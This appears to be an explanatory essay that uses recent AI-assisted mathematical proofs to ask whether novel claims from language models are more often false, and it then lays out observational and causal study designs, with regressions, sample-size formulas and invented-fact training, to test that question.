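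In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force, as Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They relied heavily on AI for both proofs, and both have Lean versions. The Navier–Stokes proof starts with a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales. It then shows rigorously that the approximation can be turned into an exact solution.

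Tao ranks the results by how well people understand them. The Euler proof is readable, while the Navier–Stokes proof still needs a proper write-up. Alpöge released a third result, a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, only as Lean code. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the code runs to 17 million lines, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers before they understood why it was right.

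Most of the novelty in these cases is in the proof, not the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, must appear in training data thousands of times as a conjecture. But a long proof of an open problem contains many intermediate claims that nobody had made before, and in a verified proof all of them are true.

People can also check outputs. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a method for finding one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades, and the best earlier one was only very slightly slower. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were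 "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They verified the argument carefully, then simplified it. Expert reading is slower and more fallible than Lean. Aaronson says of another AI-generated proof from the same week that its Lean version gives more certainty than journals normally require.

### How many attempts failed?

These results refute any general claim that model outputs are unreliable if they are new. They don't show how often the models were wrong, because with a near-perfect checker, the published proofs would look the same whether one candidate in 20 was right or one in 1,000.

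The best available figures are for OpenAI's September proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents (copies of the model working together) generated roughly 130 billion tokens on the problem. The resulting paper has 166 pages. If a page holds about 1,000 tokens, the agents produced nearly 800,000 tokens for each token in the paper. This suggests that a great deal of work never reached the final proof, but the ratio isn't an error rate, because most of the other tokens were presumably planning, calculation and messages.

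According to a Portuguese-language article, *Navier-Stokes* (2026), OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that blowup occurs and others to prove that flows always stay smooth. The November proof appears to show that flows do not always stay smooth, so the second set of groups probably had no chance of succeeding.

OpenAI's agents also generated about 170 billion tokens on other problems. They succeeded on the Euler equations, and The Brighter Side News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports that they also worked on several more of the Millennium Prize Problems. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus had complained that OpenAI gave "a numerator without a denominator" for an earlier set of results. An OpenAI researcher had acknowledged failures on other problems, but the company didn't list them. Aaronson and Tao don't give a count of failed attempts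 for the November results either.

The timing suggests that the raw error rate wasn't extremely high. OpenAI's agents finished their proof after 88 hours, and translating it into Lean took another 17, so they didn't find it by checking millions of complete candidates in Lean. They must have caught most of their own mistakes while they worked.

Checking intermediate steps helps greatly with long arguments. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof will be right about once in 23,000 attempts. If the model can check each step and retry the failures, it can finish the proof in about 1,010 single-step attempts. Models have probably also become better at individual steps. The mathematician Antonio Auffinger, quoted in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), recalls constant hallucinations only a year earlier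 and says that AI can now sustain long arguments, though this is his impression rather than a measured rate.

### Claims with no cheap test

Most statements about the world can't be checked by a program the way Lean checks proofs. A proof contains everything needed to check it, whereas the truth of "Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday" depends on an event outside the text. If nobody recorded what she ate, more computation won't determine whether the sentence is true.

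In other cases a test exists but is expensive. Suppose a laboratory test of a new material costs $10,000 and 5% of candidates are good. Finding one good material then costs $200,000 on average. If the laboratory first screens candidates with the checker that passes 95% of good ones and 2% of bad ones, it needs only 1.4 tests per success, or about $14,000. A cheap, imperfect check is valuable here because a better one follows. It would be much less reassuring on its own, and Liu and colleagues say that their screened crystals need rigorous calculations before anyone treats them as discoveries.

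For ordinary text, the easiest checker to run is often another language model, or the same one again, as in Chain of Verification. Such checks help less if the checker makes the same mistakes as the generator. A model that learned a popular myth from its training data may well approve that myth when it reviews an answer. In the original example, a second checker with the same pass rates would raise the share of right candidates from 71% to 99% if its errors were independent of the first checker's, but would leave it at 71% if it made exactly the same errors.

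Some factual claims are easy to check, but people fail to check them. In the New York trademark dispute, for example, looking up each citation in a legal database would have exposed the nonexistent cases that AI review had missed. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder, because somebody has to read the case and use judgement.

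## What experiment would settle whether novelty raises the error rate?

Apparently nobody has yet sorted a large sample of a model's claims by both truth and novelty. Zhang and colleagues came close by comparing the accuracy of short answers with how often their wording occurs in the training corpus. But they counted only exact matches, and they acknowledge that their results are correlational.

Settling the question would take two studies. An observational study would measure whether a model's new claims are false more often than its reproduced ones. A causal study would control what a model learns, to test whether a claim's absence from the training data causes the model to get it wrong.

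### Sorting one model's claims

The observational study needs a model that writes good long answers and has a public training corpus, such as an OLMo model. The researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 400 subjects, from famous to obscure, and ask the model for a short article about each. For a random half of them, make the request unusual, for instance by asking for the events in reverse order.
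2. Split each article into single claims.
3. Have people check every claim against reliable sources without seeing its novelty scores.
4. Have other people score each claim's novelty without knowing whether it is true.

Steps 3 and 4 need separate teams because scoring rules that mix the two qualities can create a correlation, as Whiteboard's partly did.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, show why step 2 matters. ChatGPT wrote in one biography that a man was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia. The date is right but the place is wrong, so a single label for the sentence would misclassify one of them. The researchers labelled 18,785 words and short phrases across 157 biographies and found that 15% were false.

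The novelty team would give each claim three scores. Wording novelty is the share of the claim's five-word sequences that don't appear in the corpus. To score claim novelty, a program would retrieve the corpus passages closest in meaning to the claim, and people would check whether any of them states it. Task novelty depends only on whether the request was ordinary or unusual.

The researchers could then fit a regression:

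log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁W + b₂C + b₃T + c₁P + c₂S + c₃D + c₄M

Here p is the probability that the claim is false. W is wording novelty, C is 1 for a new claim and 0 for a reproduced one, and T is 1 for an unusual request and 0 for an ordinary one. The controls are the subject's popularity (P), the claim's specificity (S), the question's difficulty (D) and the model's confidence (M). To express the result in percentage points, the researchers would predict each claim's error probability twice, with C = 1 and C = 0, and average the differences.

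### What the controls remove

| Control | What it removes | When it removes too much |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | The tendency of obscure subjects to produce both new claims and errors | When "novel" is meant to include rare subjects |
| Specificity | The tendency of exact details to be both wrong and missing from the corpus | When unusual requests cause errors by drawing out exact details |
| Difficulty | Questions that are hard for anybody | When the measure of difficulty is the model's own mistakes |
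| Confidence | Errors that the model's probabilities already signal | When novelty causes errors by making the model unsure |

Specificity probably affects the error rate. In the biographies that Yeh and colleagues studied, 36.2% of numbers were false, compared with 13.4% of the words in people's names. If new claims contain more numbers, they will be false more often for that reason alone. The experiment also needs to measure difficulty without using the model, for example by timing how long people take to find the answer.

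Confidence is the most troublesome control because it may be a mediator, a step by which novelty causes errors. Adjusting for a mediator removes that part of the effect, which can make the estimate larger. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case in which more education raises women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking raises the estimate to 13 points because it removes the benefit that educated women get from smoking less. Similarly, if new claims lower a model's confidence and lower confidence leads to more cautious wording, adjusting for confidence could make novelty look more harmful than it is.

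The main estimate should therefore leave confidence out. A second estimate that includes it would show whether novelty predicts errors that the model's own probabilities don't predict. The total effect of an unusual request needs a separate regression without W, C, S and M, because the request may cause errors by changing what the model writes, and controlling for those variables could hide that part of the effect. Smit and colleagues cite a review in which about 7 in 10 studies of several risk factors adjusted each factor for all the others, which can lead to this mistake.

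False claims are less likely to appear in the corpus, and no control removes this selection effect. The regression can therefore measure the association between a claim's novelty and error, but it can't show that novelty causes error. It can estimate the causal effect of unusual requests on error, because the researchers assign those requests at random.

### How many claims?

Suppose 10% of reproduced claims and 15% of new ones are false. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for the number of independent observations needed in each group:

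m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, m is 7.84 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680 claims per group.

Claims from one article are not independent. If the model confuses two people with the same name, for example, it may get a whole series of details wrong. When every claim in an article belongs to the same group, the researchers should multiply m by the design effect

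1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of claims per article and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 claims per article and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,980 claims, or 99 articles. This applies to the comparison of ordinary and unusual requests, for which 400 articles are more than enough.

New and reproduced claims usually occur in the same article, so researchers can compare them on the same subject and request. Lange, Kasza and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials*, show that the design effect is about 1 or lower when members of a cluster are assigned to groups individually. But nobody assigns novelty at random, so the researchers should plan for a larger sample than this result implies. If only a fifth of the claims are new, the study needs about 470 new and 1,880 reproduced claims before adjusting for clustering.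 Even with the full design effect of 2.9, it would need about 340 articles.

The analysis must allow for clustering too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error on one reading test was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Understating the standard error that much can make noise look like a clear result. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is free software that calculates sample sizes and resamples whole clusters.

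The researchers should also name one main comparison in advance, because testing many combinations of novelty score and control will produce some differences by chance. When Chandrahas reanalysed a ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons.

### Unfamiliar truths and missed paraphrases

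People who check claims can still find a claim unfamiliar when its novelty score is hidden from them. If they tend to mark unfamiliar truths as errors, novelty will appear to raise the error rate even if it doesn't.

Suppose 10% of claims are false in both groups and the checkers catch every error. They also wrongly reject 2% of true reproduced claims and 8% of true new ones. The measured error rates will be 11.8% and 17.2%, a gap of more than five points where none exists. If the researchers know the checkers' rates, they can recover the true one:

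true error rate = (measured rate − f)/(s − f)

Here f is the share of true claims that the checkers reject, and s is the share of false claims that they catch. With f = 0.08 and s = 1, the estimated error rate for the new claims is (0.172 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08) = 0.10. To estimate f, the researchers could mix in true statements that the corpus doesn't contain, such as details from paper archives, and count how many the checkers reject. They need a separate estimate of f for familiar claims.

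Even experts made this mistake with several of GPT-6 Astra's physics answers. Automatic grading can have a similar bias. When Zhang and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer, answers taken from a passage were marked right more often if their wording was common in the corpus. The link was noticeably weaker under a looser rule based on overlapping words, perhaps because the strict rule had rejected correct answers in rarer wording.

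Some claims can't be checked. *JointCQ* (2025) labels these "unverifiable", separately from "correct" and "hallucinated" (here meaning false according to external evidence). New claims are probably harder to verify, so dropping the unverifiable ones could distort the comparison. If 50 of 500 new claims are false and another 100 are unverifiable, the error rate is between 10% and 30%. The study should report that range as well as the 12.5% error rate among the 400 claims that people could check.

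Corpus searches usually make the gap look smaller, which is the opposite of the effect suspicious checkers have. If a search misses the source of a quarter of the 800 reproduced claims in the earlier hypothetical example, the measured error rate for new claims falls from 30% to 17.5%, because 200 mostly true claims are wrongly counted as new.

Searching for more versions of a name finds more sources but also more irrelevant passages. Gottesman and colleagues found that as they retrieved more passages, the share that mentioned the right subject fell as low as 27% with string searches but stayed above 97% with their labelled corpus. Their models are too small to write good long answers but could be used for a pilot study. For a larger corpus, researchers could paraphrase several hundred of its statements, search for the paraphrases, and use the share of searches that miss the original statement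 to correct the results.

### Training on an invented world

In the causal study, the researchers would invent the facts, so they would know which claims are true and which ones the model has seen. Much of the material is available in *FictionalQA*, by Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write 15 documents about each, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. GPT-4o also wrote 7,500 questions. Kirchenbauer's team removed duplicates and questions it could answer without the documents, which left 3,036.

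Their results also contain a warning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two-thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text, and gave it multiple-choice questions about all of them:

| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose almost as much on events that the model had never seen, so it must have learned something other than the individual facts, such as what answers in these documents tend to look like. Flawed questions contributed too. The wrong option "Western and Eastern" appeared in about a third of them, and the model had initially chosen it on 54 of the 183 questions about unseen events that it learned to answer. Looking only at the final scores could lead readers to conclude that novelty hardly matters, so the unseen condition needs its own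 baseline. Open questions would also be safer than multiple choice.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly ask for simple facts stated in a single document, so the new study would need to add claims that follow from two facts together. Suppose the claim is that Ida Marrow works on Carrow Island. The training documents could treat it in three ways:

- **Stated:** they say that she works at Tolven lighthouse, that the lighthouse is on Carrow Island, and that she works on Carrow Island.
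- **Derivable:** they give only the first two facts.
- **Not derivable:** they say where she works but never where the lighthouse is.

The researchers would train three copies of a model and rotate the claims, so that each claim is stated in one copy's training data, derivable from another's and not derivable from the third's. Filler sentences would make each name appear equally often in all three. Comparing the same claims across conditions keeps the questions and answers identical and reduces noise. If errors in two conditions have a correlation of 0.3, testing about 480 claims in both would be enough to detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%.

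The derivable condition still requires an extra step. To measure how hard that step is, the researchers could put both facts in the prompt and ask for the conclusion. Suppose the model gets 99% of these right and recalls each fact 98% of the time without help. If the errors are independent, it should answer 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 95% of derivable questions correctly. If its error rate were 20% instead of the expected 5%, the difference would need another explanation.

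Such an excess could mean that the model is bad at combining stored facts without writing them out, so the researchers should also let it write them out before answering. They should test several kinds of derivation, since earlier experiments found that models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned.

### What each hypothesis predicts

A fourth condition would test whether models go wrong by following patterns too closely, as in the "Dubai" example. The documents would state the claim, but it would be an exception to a pattern, because nearly everyone else who works at a lighthouse would work on Osk Island.

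Models pick up such patterns easily. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught five models the home cities of made-up people and the languages spoken by a fifth of those people. The models then correctly inferred the languages of the rest. The models also learned arbitrary links, such as one between sports and music, sometimes from as few as four people per link. Huang, Zhu and colleagues call the inferences from these links hallucinations, but the links had no exceptions in the invented data, so the inferences were arguably reasonable. In the new study, the researchers would decide in advance which people break the pattern.

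The error rates should differ as follows if the model has to answer every question:

| Test claim | Novelty itself causes errors | Missing information causes errors | Misleading patterns cause errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Few | Few | Few |
| Stated, but an exception | Few | Few | Many |
| Derivable | More than recall and the extra step explain | No more than these explain | No more than these explain, unless a pattern points elsewhere |
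| Not derivable | Close to guessing | Close to guessing | Close to guessing, or worse if a pattern misleads |

More than one of these hypotheses may be true. The last row provides little evidence about which are true, because no model can reliably name the right island without information. With 20 equally likely islands, a guess is wrong 95% of the time.

The last row becomes informative when the model is allowed to decline to answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses a similar test, with questions about concepts that don't exist, and reports that models behave much the same on these as on rare real concepts. Researchers running the experiment should therefore ask every question twice, once requiring an answer and once allowing "I don't know".

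Researchers should also report errors both as a share of all questions and as a share of the questions answered. If a model declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 12 of the other 60 wrong, these rates are 12% and 20%. The second rate can mislead when models decline more often in one condition, because the questions they still answer may be unusually easy. In the observational study, a model can leave out low-confidence details, so researchers should also report the number of claims per article.

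### What would refute the belief?

Failing to find a difference in error rates wouldn't show that novelty has no effect, since a small study can easily miss one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a better approach, in which researchers decide before the experiment how small a difference must be to count as none. They also check the method on a comparison with no true difference and on others with a known one. Here, the researchers could split the reproduced claims into two random groups, which should have similar error rates, and then insert extra errors into one group to see whether the analysis detects the increase.

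If the 95% confidence interval for P(false | new) − P(false | reproduced) is entirely below zero, the belief that novelty raises the error rate is wrong for that model and those requests. If the interval includes zero but stays below two percentage points, any extra error is small. Showing this requires a much larger study than detecting a five-point gap. If the true error rate is 10% in both groups, the study needs about 3,500 independent claims per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point difference.

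The derivable claims decide whether the causal version of the belief holds. It fails if their error rate is less than two points above what recall and the extra step explain, across several kinds of derivation and model sizes. It could fail even if new claims were false more often in the observational study, because the selection effect alone can produce that gap. The result might still not hold for models trained on the invented facts during pretraining. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made invented facts 5% of the training mixture and don't know whether they would have any effect as a tiny share of trillions of tokens.
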